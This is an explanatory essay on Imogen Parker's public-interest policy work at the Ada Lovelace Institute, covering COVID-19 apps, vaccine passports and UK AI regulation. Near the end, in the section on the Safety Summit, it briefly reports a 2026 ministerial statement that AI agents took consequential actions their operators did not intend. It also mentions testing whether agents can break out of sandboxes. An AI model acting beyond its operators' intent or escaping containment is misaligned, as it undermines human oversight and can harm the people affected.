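# Imogen Parker's work on public-interest AI policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute

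## Imogen Parker's career and her role at the Ada Lovelace Institute

Imogen Parker is a British policy researcher who works on how governments use and regulate data and artificial intelligence. She is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London that the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up in 2018 to make data and AI work for people and society. Parker led the planning for the institute and has held senior posts there since at least 2020. In that time she has taken public positions on COVID-19 apps and vaccine passports, AI regulation in the UK, and the use of AI in public services.

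Although Parker holds no public office or regulatory role, her work matters to AI policy, mainly because she usually starts with the council, hospital or school that adopts a system and the people it affects. Much of the policy debate instead concerns the companies that build the most capable models. In *Making AI work for people and society* (2024), her first column for Global Government Forum, a publication for civil servants, she complained of a polarised debate and a "real lack of evidence about impacts and efficacy". In most of her writing since then, she has tried to describe what that evidence should look like and what governments should do until they have it.

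### From social policy to technology

Parker came to technology through social policy. She is a Policy Fellow at Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, and the earliest post in its profile of her, *Imogen Parker*, appears to be at the consultancy FreshMinds, where she managed research on public services. She then worked on public service reform as a research fellow at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank. At Citizens Advice, a national charity that gives free advice, she was acting head of policy research for "Citizens and Democracy". Her subjects over these years included vocational education, domestic abuse, early years and legal aid.

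She also worked with Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, to create 5Rights, a charity for children's digital rights. Parker had researched young people's experience of online spaces more than a decade before the 2024 column, and she says this research was part of why she helped start both 5Rights and Ada. In *Online harms*, Parker (2026) argued for tougher regulation of online platforms, based on two years of research with 14- to 24-year-olds.

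Parker draws a general lesson from only one of these jobs, her work at Citizens Advice. She writes that she saw there the harm to people's lives when public services failed to meet their needs. She concluded that "pulling the 'right' policy lever is important but not enough on its own." Somebody also has to find out how the policy works for the people who deliver it and the people who depend on it. A benefit rule, for instance, can be well designed and still fail because claimants cannot follow the form or the office has too few staff to process it.

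This account is a recollection from a column that introduced Parker to new readers. An advice charity also gives a skewed view of policy, because people go there with problems and the staff see policies fail far more often than succeed. But the rule would hold even if failure were rare, because a policy's success also has to be visible in its delivery.

Parker and her colleague Matt Davies turned the rule into three questions about any AI system: does it work, does it work well enough for everyone, and does it work in context, such as on the street or in a classroom, as well as under test conditions? A system can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Speech-to-text software might be accurate on average but poor on some accents, or it might handle every accent and still do harm in an office where nobody has time to check the notes. Ada calls this approach "sociotechnical", which means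 studying a technology together with the people, institutions, laws and habits that determine what it does in practice.

### The founding of Ada

Immediately before joining Ada, Parker headed the Nuffield Foundation's programmes on justice, rights and digital society. The foundation spent about six months gathering partners, and in March 2018 it announced that it would put £5 million over five years into the new institute. The partners were the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society, the Wellcome Trust, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the trade association techUK, and an initiative of the Omidyar Network that later became the philanthropic organisation Luminate.

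That same month, a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian for the first time, and the press was reporting widely on the alleged use of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, cited both cases. She argued that the public often gets to scrutinise such technology only after something has gone wrong, and that the new institute should start the conversation before then.

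Accounts of Parker's share in founding the Ada Lovelace Institute differ slightly in emphasis but are compatible. According to *Imogen Parker*, a profile by Revolving Doors, a charity of which she is a trustee, she led the institute's scoping and development. Her Cambridge profile, written while she was at Nuffield, describes her as "strategic lead" for the project. The institute's own biography makes a more modest claim, that she "worked in collaboration with the founding partner organisations". People tend to supply such profiles themselves, so none is strong evidence alone, but the Cambridge one deserves the most weight because it describes work then in progress. Reema Patel, the institute's former head of public engagement, was also on the founding team in 2018, according to CogX's conference profile *Reema Patel*.

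Ada describes itself as independent of government and industry. Nuffield still funds it, and in *Our funders* Ada also thanks the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation for additional money. In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, granted it a further $500,000 over two years. No technology company appears among these funders. Ada still has some ties to government and industry, since the research council distributes public money and techUK, a founding partner, represents technology firms. Ada is also not independent of Nuffield, which chose its current director, Gaia Marcus (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024).

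### How Ada works

Ada called itself a "research institute and deliberative body" in *Our Strategy 2019–2020* (2020). In a deliberation, a small group hears evidence, questions experts and discusses the issue before reaching a view, whereas a survey records what many people think at a given moment, often about something they have barely considered. Ada uses both methods. Its early work, which the Nuffield Foundation described in *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute*, included a survey on facial recognition and a Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which members of the public considered technologies that identify people by their bodies.

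Ada combined several of its methods in its project on vaccine passports, which are documents or apps that show a person's vaccination status so they can enter a place or take part in an activity. The project began in January 2021 with a public call for evidence, as Ada recounts in *Vaccine passports and COVID-19 status apps*. Ada also convened specialists from several disciplines for a rapid deliberation, chaired by Professor Sir Jonathan Montgomery, and published their findings in February. It held expert panels, tracked schemes around the world, and on 10 May published a full report with a press release, *Six requirements the UK, and other national governments, must meet* (2021).

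Four months is quick for a project of that size. Ada could work that fast because it was assembling and weighing other people's knowledge. It ran no study of its own on whether passports reduce infection, so its conclusions could be only as firm as the science available that spring.

Some of the work is much slower. For the research on young people online, Ada and its partners trained ten young people as peer researchers, who then carried out research with others of their generation. A social work organisation helped them reach participants whom standard studies tend to miss. People may tell a peer things they would not tell a stranger, but a project like this can describe an experience in detail without showing how common it is.

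The research is meant to change decisions, so Ada's staff also brief parliamentarians, talk to officials and appear in the press. In one job description, *Public Services Research Lead* (2025), Ada allotted 60% of the post to research, writing and convening, 20% to strategy for public services, 10% to policy and practice recommendations, and the rest to management. The postholder would develop the strategy with an associate director and sometimes stand in for associate directors in public.

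On its page for *Exit through the App Store?*, an April 2020 rapid review of COVID-19 technologies, Ada reports that the MP Darren Jones took the review to the Commons Science and Technology Committee and that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, used it as evidence. Ada also reports that Parker and Carly Kind, then its director, were invited to advise at a roundtable with NHSX, the health service's digital unit. Ada compiled this list itself, and one entry relies on an unnamed Whitehall source. The list is good evidence that people close to the decisions read the review, but much weaker evidence that the review changed any decision.

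### Her posts at Ada

Parker was head of policy in 2020, according to SCL's news item *no red lines, no green lights* (7 July 2020) and Technology Networks' introduction to an interview with her about the April review. By 10 May 2021 she was an associate director, the title used in Ada's press release on vaccine passports.

The name of her area is less certain. Her undated Revolving Doors profile gives it as "Public and Social Policy". The note under her column of 9 June 2026 gives "Society, justice & public services", as does Ada's biography of her, but the note matches the one under her first column word for word and may not have been revised. In September 2025, Ada advertised the research post as reporting to an unnamed "Associate Director, Social and Economic Policy", which could be Parker's job under a newer name. *Matt Davies*, a staff biography, places Ada's "Economic and Social Policy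 Lead" within the Society, Justice and Public Services domain, so the labels seem to overlap. Her rank and field are clear enough, and no later change of post is known.

### Who wrote what

Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's work appears under Parker's name, some under her colleagues' names, and some as the institute's position. The attribution varies by subject, and anyone who quotes her needs to know which applies.

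Parker was closely involved in the pandemic work. Technology Networks names her as a co-author of the April 2020 review, and she wrote the blog post accompanying Ada's July 2020 report on what the public thought of COVID-19 technologies. She wrote the May 2021 vaccine passport report with Elliot Jones and Gavin Freeguard (Jones, Parker and Freeguard, 2021). Her clearest individual statement from the period is in the medical journal *BMJ*, where she alone signed the "No" side of a 2021 debate on covid passes. These are a wider form of vaccine passport that also accepts a recent negative test or evidence of past infection.

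Parker has played a smaller part in the institute's work on regulation. Harry Farmer wrote *Regulate to innovate* (2021), a report on how the UK might regulate AI, with Parker as a contributing author. In March 2023 the government set out its own plans in a white paper, a policy document that often comes before a draft law. After that, Ada's spokesperson was often Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, he had previously led work on regulation at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body.

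Birtwistle gave evidence on the white paper to a House of Lords committee, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The other two witnesses on the panel came from the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, both founding partners of Ada, which suggests that the group of people involved in British AI policy was small. He also commented for Ada in the press, for example in BusinessCloud. Ada's main response, the briefing *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), made 18 recommendations. These are the institute's position, and none can be attributed to Parker personally without a separate statement from her.

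She has written far more under her own name on public services. In 2024, Global Government Forum invited her to share Ada's thinking regularly with its international readership of officials. Its *All posts by Imogen Parker* has eight columns from September 2024 to May 2025, and the Forum had published ten more by June 2026. Most are about AI in the public sector, including how governments buy it, how open they are about it, and whether it saves as much time as they hope.

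Even these columns are only partly personal. Parker introduced the series as a place for "some of the Institute's emerging thinking", and she often writes "we". The findings she reports are a team's work, but she puts her own name to the advice she gives governments, usually with the institute's backing. Ideas also pass between her and the institute. The three questions that she and Davies asked in 2024 reappear almost unchanged in Marcus's foreword to *Strategy 2025–28*, which adds a fourth, about the power and values embedded in the technologies.

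## COVID-19 contact-tracing apps and vaccine passports

On 20 April 2020, four weeks into the first national lockdown, Ada published *Exit through the App Store?*, its rapid review of three technologies that governments hoped would help them lift restrictions. Symptom trackers ask people to report how they feel so researchers can follow the disease. Contact-tracing apps use phones to identify and warn people who have been near an infected person. Immunity certificates would have shown that the holder had already had the virus and was presumably immune for a while.

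The Ada Lovelace Institute found no evidence to justify an immediate national roll-out of symptom trackers, contact-tracing apps or immunity certificates. Symptom trackers carried the fewest risks but produced patchy data. Immunity certificates had no scientific basis, because no reliable test for immunity existed and nobody knew how long immunity lasted. They could also give people a reason to get infected. The institute reprinted the historian Kathryn Olivarius's account of nineteenth-century New Orleans, where employers and insurers turned away white newcomers who had not yet survived yellow fever, and many immigrants deliberately tried to catch it.

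Contact tracing was the urgent case because the NHS was already developing an app. For such an app to work, an infected person must have it, get tested and report the result, and the people they met must also have it and stay at home when it warns them. Since both people need the app, 60% take-up would cover 36% of encounters if users mixed evenly with everyone else, and 30% take-up would cover 9%. The institute wanted whoever approved an app to consider whether it could reach more than 60% of the population and whether tests were widely available. On the evidence available in April 2020, Ada judged that the technical limits and social risks outweighed the benefit.

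Ada asked the government to set up a Group of Advisors on Technology in Emergencies to work alongside the existing scientific advisers. The group would have included social scientists and representatives of vulnerable groups, and would have decided when an app was ready. Ada also asked for an Act of Parliament to limit who could see the data and require that it be deleted after a set period. The Act would have barred officials from using the data in immigration cases or to refuse benefits, and employers from using it to sack people. Installing the app would have remained voluntary. Ada wanted sunset clauses too, which are legal provisions that end a measure on a set date unless it is renewed.

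It is unclear how much of this was Parker's work. The review's credits name only the Ada Lovelace Institute and Peter Wells, who assisted, and the institute's news item announcing the review quotes only Carly Kind. Technology Networks, however, calls Parker a co-author, so the recommendations are best read as a position she helped to write.

### What became of the app

The warning about haste looked sound within weeks. The NHS tried the first version of its app on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, and the government dropped it in June after tests showed it detected only about 4% of nearby iPhones. The replacement came out in England and Wales on 24 September, four months after the first European apps, according to *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*. The new app identified exposures on the user's phone, which limited data sharing, and users had no legal duty to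 isolate on its advice alone.

That design was close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted, but the app's governance was not. The government never brought in a dedicated Act, and it launched the app without the advisory group, although the institute reports that four organisations had offered to form one.

The NHS COVID-19 app seems to have worked. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant and colleagues (2021) estimated in two ways how many cases it averted up to the end of 2020. They modelled how many onward infections its warnings prevented, using the number of warnings and the share of warned people who later tested positive (about 6%), and got 284,000. They got 594,000 by comparing neighbouring local authorities with different levels of app use. Kendall and colleagues (2023) estimated that the app averted about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first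 year.

These estimates have wide ranges. The modelling depends on how much people cut their contacts after a warning, which phones don't record. The comparison of neighbouring areas could overstate the app's effect if people in more cautious areas were also more likely to install it. Members of the research team had also advised the NHS on the app. But the lowest plausible figure for 2020 is above 100,000 cases, and two quite different methods support the same conclusion.

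This counts against part of the April 2020 review. The app was worth having even though only about 28% of the population used it regularly, less than half the level Ada had asked decision-makers to consider. At that level, by the simple calculation above, both people had the app in roughly 8% of encounters. More than 16 million people used it despite the lack of an Act. The review's "not yet" holds up better, because testing was scarce in April 2020 and the app at the time could not detect most phones. Asking for evidence first is also difficult, since nobody could have learned how many infections an app prevents without letting many people use one. Such a rule has to allow for trials like the one on the Isle of Wight, which exposed a bad design on a small scale.

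### Six requirements at a nightclub door

Immunity certificates returned in early 2021 as vaccine passports. Ada put them to the expert panel chaired by Sir Jonathan Montgomery; Parker was not listed as a member. Ada Lovelace Institute's *What place should COVID-19 vaccine passports have in society?* (2021) gives the majority view that a roll-out was "not currently justified". Vaccination clearly protected the person who had it, but in February 2021 nobody could say how much it stopped that person from infecting others, which is what matters to the people around them. The panel still wanted the government to write rules urgently, because companies and other countries were already building passports.

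Three months later, Jones, Parker and Freeguard's *Checkpoints for vaccine passports* (2021) set out six requirements that a scheme would have to meet before it could do more good than harm. Nightclub entry is a useful test of these requirements because the case for a pass is unusually strong there. Trish Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, told MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the worst place for transmission was a small, unventilated space where people stay close together for a long time making a noise, and gave a basement club as an example (*Oral evidence*, 2021).

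The first requirement is scientific confidence that the pass will improve public health. Before clubs start scanning passes, the government should decide how far vaccination must cut transmission for a pass to be worthwhile, and compare the pass with alternatives such as better ventilation. Most schemes treated a negative test as valid for 24 to 72 hours, so a clubber who tested on Thursday might be infectious by Saturday night. If home tests became accurate enough, people could show a result at the door and would not need a digital record.

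The scheme also needs a clear and limited purpose, which is harder to define for a nightclub pass than it seems. When the Scottish Parliament backed such a scheme in September 2021, its motion gave several aims, including reducing the impact of transmission and encouraging more people to get vaccinated (Scottish Parliament, *Vaccination certification*, 2021). Those two aims need different measures of success, because a pass could fail to prevent any infections in nightclubs but still lead thousands of young people to get vaccinated.

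On ethics and law, the third area, Jones and colleagues wanted published impact assessments, primary legislation, and a way for people to seek redress. A woman with a medical reason not to be vaccinated would need to know whether the club may refuse her, and whom to complain to if it does. The bar staff would need to know how the same rule applies to them, because they could lose their jobs. Scotland used regulations, which get less parliamentary scrutiny than an Act.

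The fourth requirement, sociotechnical design, covers everything around the app, such as training door staff, deciding what happens when a phone battery dies, and making sure the scanner shows only a yes or no rather than a medical history. The fifth, public legitimacy, means that the people affected accept the scheme as justified and properly governed. Ada's public engagement in 2020 found that people judge an app along with the system around it, so someone who distrusts the door staff has little reason to trust the scan.

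The last requirement concerns the period after the pandemic. Once clubs have scanners and customers are used to them, a later government could add other checks. Vaccine passports may also exclude foreign students whose vaccines the British system does not recognise, and they give rich countries that want to reopen their nightlife another reason to hoard doses.

These conditions are demanding, as Jones and colleagues acknowledged, though they allowed that a scheme might meet them. The weakness is that they gave the requirements no weights. They also told governments to set the acceptable reduction in transmission without proposing one, so two ministers could follow the report carefully and reach opposite decisions. An official in a hurry might also conclude that no scheme could meet all six requirements in time, which in a fast-moving epidemic amounts to refusing any scheme.

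Parliamentarians heard these arguments, though apparently not from Parker. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee does not list her among the oral witnesses to its inquiry on certification, and no written evidence in her own name is known. Montgomery spoke for the institute when the Scottish Parliament's COVID-19 Recovery Committee took evidence on Scotland's scheme. The Commons committee took a harsher view than Ada. It saw "no justification" for a scheme and expected one to discriminate, according to Civil Service World's *'No justification' for vaccine passports, MPs say*.

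### The *BMJ* debate

In November 2021, Parker argued the "No" side in *Are vaccine passports and covid passes a valid alternative to lockdown?* Daniel Sleat and Kirsty Innes of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued the "Yes" side.

They defended the wider covid pass, which shuts out fewer people than a passport based on vaccination alone. They argued that if cases surged again, the government would have to either order everyone to stay at home or restrict only those with the virus. As safeguards, they wanted the law to confine the pass to the COVID-19 pandemic and include a sunset clause, as in Denmark and Israel, and they suggested that ministers could switch the requirement off when infections fell below an agreed level. They also wanted the technology to let people prove their status without revealing anything else.

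Vaccine passport schemes exclude anyone without the right proof, infected or not, and admit some infected people who have it. The choice on offer was too narrow, because governments also had masks, ventilation and sick pay available.

Sleat and Innes supported their case with two figures. Using a model of the virus that researchers at Imperial College London had built in June, their institute had calculated that mandatory passes for crowded indoor and mass events could have cut cases and deaths by as much as 30% in the weeks after restrictions ended in England on 19 July 2021. Such a model is useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions, but the institute published the analysis on 6 July, before the reopening, when nobody had observed the effect of a pass. The real benefit would be smaller if vaccinated people passed on new variants more easily than the model assumed, or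 if people held parties at home instead of going to clubs.

The other figure came from the government's trial events, where testing found 28 cases among the 7,764 participants who completed all their tests, or about 0.4%. This is very weak evidence of how well a vaccine passport would work in a winter with high infection rates. The programme had no comparison group of similar events without entry checks, and its first phase took place in spring 2021, when infections in England were low. People who complete every test may also be more careful than those who don't. In addition, this phase relied on negative tests for entry, and participants could show proof of vaccination instead only in later phases.

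Parker's counter-example was Boardmasters, an outdoor music and surf festival in Cornwall that used vaccine passports with additional testing in August 2021 and still produced almost 5,000 cases. The example has the same flaw as the trial events. Without a comparable festival that had no passes, nobody can tell how many cases the checks prevented, if any. Boardmasters shows that a pass doesn't make an event safe, but Sleat and Innes had claimed only that it makes one safer, and Parker herself accepted that passports may reduce risk.

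Her main argument was about what passes might do to society, and she named three risks:

- **Segregation.** People who could not be vaccinated, or whose vaccine the scheme did not recognise, might lose access to work and social life. A pass based on tests would bring its own barriers of cost and availability.
- **Policing by third parties.** Door staff and employers would check people's status, which could add to the burdens on minority ethnic people, who already face over-policing, and on people with insecure citizenship.
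- **Lasting surveillance.** A tool that governments built for an emergency could outlive it, and later governments could add other health conditions or share data with the police or insurers. She quoted a member of Ada's expert panel: "Once the road has been built, good luck not using it."

Nobody could have estimated in 2021 how likely any of these risks was. For the third, Ada's submission to the Scottish Parliament cited as precedents the security measures that spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and India's Aadhaar identity system, which began as a limited scheme and became all but compulsory. These precedents show that the risk is real, but not how likely it was for a British covid pass.

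Parker was on the "No" side, but she wrote that Ada's research left passes open as a valid tool, provided that governments published the science behind them, compared them with other measures, fixed a narrow purpose and passed laws with sunset clauses and rights of redress. Sleat and Innes wanted several of the same safeguards, and the two sides disagreed mostly about the order of events. Sleat and Innes would have introduced passes quickly and relied on the law to contain the harm, while Parker wanted policymakers to pause and first work out whether passes were worth the trouble or a distraction from vaccinating the world.

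### Where the outcome leaves her case

The government introduced a COVID pass in England on 15 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread. Nightclubs and large events had to ask adults for evidence of vaccination or a recent negative test. The regulations were due to expire on 26 January 2022, and the government let them lapse. It shut down the contact-tracing app in April 2023.

England avoided the worst outcome on lasting surveillance. This may count against Parker, since the government built the system but did stop using it. The sunset clause, which she and her opponents had both demanded, may also deserve credit. The second reading seems better to the extent that an expiry date forces ministers to argue for an extension, but six weeks under a government keen to drop the rules is an easy test. Her worry about unequal treatment at venue entrances is harder to assess, because that would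 require good records of whom staff turned away.

The spread of Omicron supported her scientific argument. The variant infected many people who had had two doses, so a bouncer could learn much less about a customer from a vaccination record than in the summer. England's scheme was so brief, and coincided with such a large booster campaign, that its own effect on infections is almost impossible to isolate.

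The best evidence against Parker's caution concerns vaccine uptake, which she had mentioned in a single sentence as something to weigh. Melinda Mills, who had also given evidence to the Commons committee, and Tobias Rüttenauer studied six countries that made certificates mandatory. They compared vaccination in each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of countries without certificates that had followed a similar path until then. Uptake rose in France, Israel, Italy and Switzerland, beginning about 20 days before the rules took effect. They found no effect in Germany, where uptake was already average, and an unclear one in Denmark, where vaccines were still in short supply. Rules limited to nightclubs and large events were associated with higher uptake among people under 20.

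Oliu-Barton and colleagues (2022) used a different method and estimated that certificates raised vaccination by 13 percentage points of the population in France, nearly 10 in Italy and about 6 in Germany, and prevented almost 4,000 deaths in France alone. The two studies' estimates differ for Germany, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, but both found a large effect in France. That result may not apply to England, which accepted tests as an alternative and introduced certificates when most adults had already had two doses. Still, a government with many unvaccinated citizens in mid-2021 would have done real harm by waiting until it had satisfied all six requirements. Ada had also feared that compulsion would deepen distrust among people who still refused vaccination, which neither study measured.

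The Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review of apps and passports around the world, and followed it with a briefing for policymakers, *Answers in the App Store?* (2023). According to Biometric Update's *We will never know exactly how effective digital health passes were*, the institute criticised governments for rolling out these tools without a clear idea of what would count as evidence that they worked. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *How to improve contact tracing apps for future public health crises* (2022), a post on the second anniversary of the 2020 review, had made a similar point about apps. It said that debate centred on their technical design and the number of downloads, which give only a limited picture of how they perform in practice.

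The complaint is more justified for England's pass than for its app, because researchers did estimate the app's effect, though only within a wide range. In May 2021, Jones and colleagues had asked governments to settle on measures of success before going further with passports. Ministers could have tested the pass in nightclubs quickly by starting the scheme in some cities two weeks before others and comparing infections and vaccinations between them.

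## Regulating AI in the UK, from the 2023 white paper to 2026

Ada made its main case for AI legislation in *Regulate to innovate*, a report by Harry Farmer published in November 2021, the same month as the *BMJ* debate. Parker is credited as a contributor, so she is more clearly linked to its argument than to anything Ada later wrote about the white paper.

Farmer and Parker argued that clear rules help companies innovate. A firm that knows what the law requires can experiment without fearing a lawsuit or scandal, and the public is more willing to trust what it sells. British firms also need standards that fit those of large markets such as the EU, or they may be unable to sell there. Farmer and Parker compared regulation to the brakes that let people drive safely. They pointed to life sciences and financial technology as British industries that had done well under robust rules. Those examples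 show that a regulated industry can thrive, but they don't prove that the rules were the cause. A medicines regulator also deals with a fairly narrow set of products, whereas AI is used in almost every part of the economy.

The government had promised a white paper for early 2022. Farmer and Parker wanted it to create a central body to oversee statutory rules on AI for every sector, while each regulator wrote a code of practice for its own sector. For instance, a rule on fairness would apply to both banks and schools, and the financial regulator would work out what it meant for loans. They also asked for more money for regulators and stronger protection for the journalists, academics and whistleblowers who hold AI companies to account.

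The Ada Lovelace Institute published two related reports in 2022. *Countermeasures*, which the institute's *GDC submission* lists among its work on regulation, called for new legislation on biometric technologies such as facial recognition. It drew on a legal review by Matthew Ryder QC and on the Citizens' Biometrics Council, whose 50 members did not accept these technologies without limits and safeguards. *Rethinking data* dealt with the power that large technology companies hold through data. It came from a working group that the institute set up in January 2020, according to its paper *The future of regulation*. Both reports give the institute's position and are not personal statements by Parker.

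### The white paper's plan

The UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* appeared in March 2023, about a year late. It set five principles for every sector. AI should be safe and secure, open enough for people to understand, and fair. Someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge its decisions and have wrongs put right.

Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, so the Financial Conduct Authority would interpret fairness for lenders and the medicines regulator would interpret safety for medical software. A central team in government would track risks, look for gaps and help regulators work together. The government would not create a new AI regulator or, at first, pass a new law. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if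 the voluntary approach worked.

The government's best argument was that the risk of an AI system depends on how it is used. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt or build on for many purposes. A chatbot built on one might summarise an article or give medical advice, and a mistake in the medical advice matters far more. A regulator that already understands patients is well placed to judge the medical use. Ministers also feared that early legislation would burden businesses and become outdated quickly, which was a reasonable worry four months after the release of ChatGPT.

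This is close to Parker's approach, since she also starts with where somebody uses a system. The government also agreed with Farmer and Parker that uncertainty about the rules was holding businesses back. They disagreed about whether principles could remove that uncertainty without a law to back them, and about what would happen in areas with no regulator to apply the principles.

### Ada's reply

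Matt Davies wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's full response in July 2023, with contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve. The institute judged the plan by three tests: coverage (whether the principles would apply across the whole economy), capability (whether regulators have the powers and money to apply them), and urgency (whether this would happen before bad practices set in).

The Ada Lovelace Institute was generous in crediting the government with adopting its 2021 proposal for statutory rules in every sector, since the white paper's five principles had no statutory force.

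Coverage was the weakest part of the plan. No regulator had clear overall responsibility for recruitment, much of education and policing, the administration of benefits and tax, or ordinary private businesses such as shops. Ada proposed a review of people's existing rights, new rights where the review found gaps, and a pilot of an "AI ombudsman" to take complaints from people with nowhere else to complain.

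On capability, some regulators had told the government they might lack the legal basis to consider the principles. Others could not demand the code or data they would need to inspect a system. Ada wanted a statutory duty, but noted that a regulator could satisfy a duty to "have regard" just by saying it had done so. It therefore asked that regulators report their progress to Parliament against set measures. It also wanted regulators to have a common set of powers, and funding on the scale of nuclear or aviation safety, where regulators spend tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

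Foundation models made regulation urgent, because a fault in one can spread to every product built on it. Ada asked the government to set aside parliamentary time for legislation and to require developers to give notice of large training runs and share information about training data, internal audits and supply chains. These duties would cover all powerful foundation models available in the UK, not only the newest. Ada accepted that regulation could begin with voluntary agreements, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had just promised the government early or priority access to their models.

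The institute also wanted clearer rules on liability. A large developer can use its contracts to push legal risk onto the smaller company that buys its model, even when only the developer could have fixed the fault. British firms mostly build on other companies' models, so they were more exposed to this risk than most.

### A rejected job application

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a supermarket chain and gets a rejection within minutes. The chain uses screening software from a small British company, which built it on an American developer's foundation model. The software has marked her down for a two-year gap in her CV, which she spent at home with a baby.

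The white paper's fairness principle clearly covers her case, but it is unclear who would apply it. Retail has no regulator of its own, and nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment. That leaves two regulators that cover the whole economy, the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for equality law. AWO, a law firm that Ada commissioned to analyse the plans, thought it unrealistic to expect either regulator to protect people reliably from harm by AI, given their powers, resources and sources of information.

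The woman could bring a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, but she would first have to discover that software had rejected her, and then find evidence of how it treated other people with similar gaps. She would have to take a claim under data protection law to a civil court. The American developer might never hear of the problem.

AWO examined software that manages shifts at work, a mortgage application that uses biometric data, and a benefits chatbot, but not hiring. In each case, it assumed that the government's plans had been adopted.

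| Use of AI | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person find out about it? | Could the person get redress in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing shifts | Unlikely | Low to medium chance | Impractical |
| Mortgage application | Medium chance | Poor chance | Yes, through a free ombudsman |
| Benefits chatbot | Very unlikely | Poor chance | Yes, through appeals and an ombudsman |

A job applicant is probably worse off than the worker in the first row, because some of the worker's protections come from already having the job. The mortgage applicant is better protected mainly because finance has a strong regulator and a free complaints service, even though the software in the two cases could be almost the same.

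An AI ombudsman would let the rejected applicant complain for free, but only if she knew she had grounds to. Ada's less prominent proposal for a right to meaningful information about decisions might help her more. It would also cover partly automated decisions, so the supermarket could not avoid it by having a manager click "reject".

The government has a case here, because discrimination in hiring is illegal whether a person or a program does it. A biased human recruiter is also hard to catch, and software may even be easier to audit, because someone can run thousands of test CVs through it. But someone has to be responsible for running those tests. In October 2025 Birtwistle told MPs and peers that recruitment still had no regulator, although any business could now buy a tool to scan CVs, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation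 of AI* (2025). He added that the Data (Use and Access) Act had made it easier to automate decisions about people without their consent.

### The Safety Summit

In its July 2023 reply, before the AI Safety Summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the event but wanted "AI safety" to cover everyday harms, such as discrimination by software that sifts job applications, as well as possible catastrophes. It wanted people affected by AI to take part alongside governments and large companies. It doubted that international agreements would achieve much unless countries had strong laws at home. Parker herself has made no known comment on the summit.

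The government chose to focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. There were good reasons for this focus. Britain can regulate its own recruiters alone, but it needs other countries' help to protect itself from a model that helps people abroad build a weapon or attack computer networks. Only a few companies build such models, and no existing regulator was responsible for them.

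Events since then have strengthened that case. In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported such cases. In the same statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he cited tests by the institute in which the length of cyber tasks that the best models could reliably finish doubled every five months from late 2024.

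Ada never dismissed extreme risks. It argued that the same institutions would address both these and everyday harms, above all regulators with the power to examine what developers do. That is partly right, since a duty to report incidents would help with both. But testing for bias against mothers and testing whether an agent can break out of its sandbox require different experts, and the two compete for funding. Birtwistle told the human rights committee that the government had since narrowed the AI Security Institute's work from safety to security and explicitly dropped algorithmic bias from its agenda. So Ada had some reason to worry that a focus on frontier AI would crowd out work on everyday harms.

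### Parker's call for upstream regulation

Parker does not seem to have given evidence on AI to a parliamentary committee, though her colleagues did so for Ada. Besides Birtwistle's appearances, Fran Bennett, then interim director, spoke about the white paper to a cross-party group of parliamentarians in June 2023, according to Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023). Parker discusses the subject mainly in her columns, most directly in her 9 June 2026 column on online harms.

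The UK was then considering banning children from social media. Parker reported that 89% of the parents and carers who answered a government consultation wanted a legal minimum age, and that several expert bodies on child safety opposed or questioned a ban. She did not take a side, but argued that dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make) and misinformation hurt adults too, and that teaching people to cope with them is no substitute for regulation. "It's time to regulate models and developers upstream," she wrote, so that products are safe before anyone uses them. Upstream regulation applies to the developers of a model or platform as well as the organisations and people who use it.

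The research behind the column involved 49 people aged 14 to 24 in Dundee, Shetland, Islington and Sandwell, including some who had experienced poverty, homelessness, social care or exclusion from school. According to the report on the Nuffield Foundation's website, participants understood quite well how platforms manipulate them, but still could not avoid explicit images, violence and unwanted contact. This is good evidence for Parker's point about education, because a teenager can know how a recommendation algorithm works and still have no way to turn it off. Some marginalised participants also found support online that they could not get nearby, which is a reason to be careful with bans.

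The evidence on AI is weaker. Participants knew less about it than about social media, and Ada itself inferred the need for rules on AI developers from their accounts. That inference works well for some of their worries, such as software that makes sexual images of real people, since developers can build in safeguards, but less well for their fear of losing creative jobs. Safety tests check for faults, and a model without faults could replace more illustrators than a faulty one.

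The general case for regulating AI upstream, at the developer, is that the developer knows most about the model and can fix a fault once for everybody. A school that buys a chatbot cannot inspect the training data, and thousands of schools should not each have to try. Rules for developers would also make it harder for them to shift blame onto the organisations and people who use their models.

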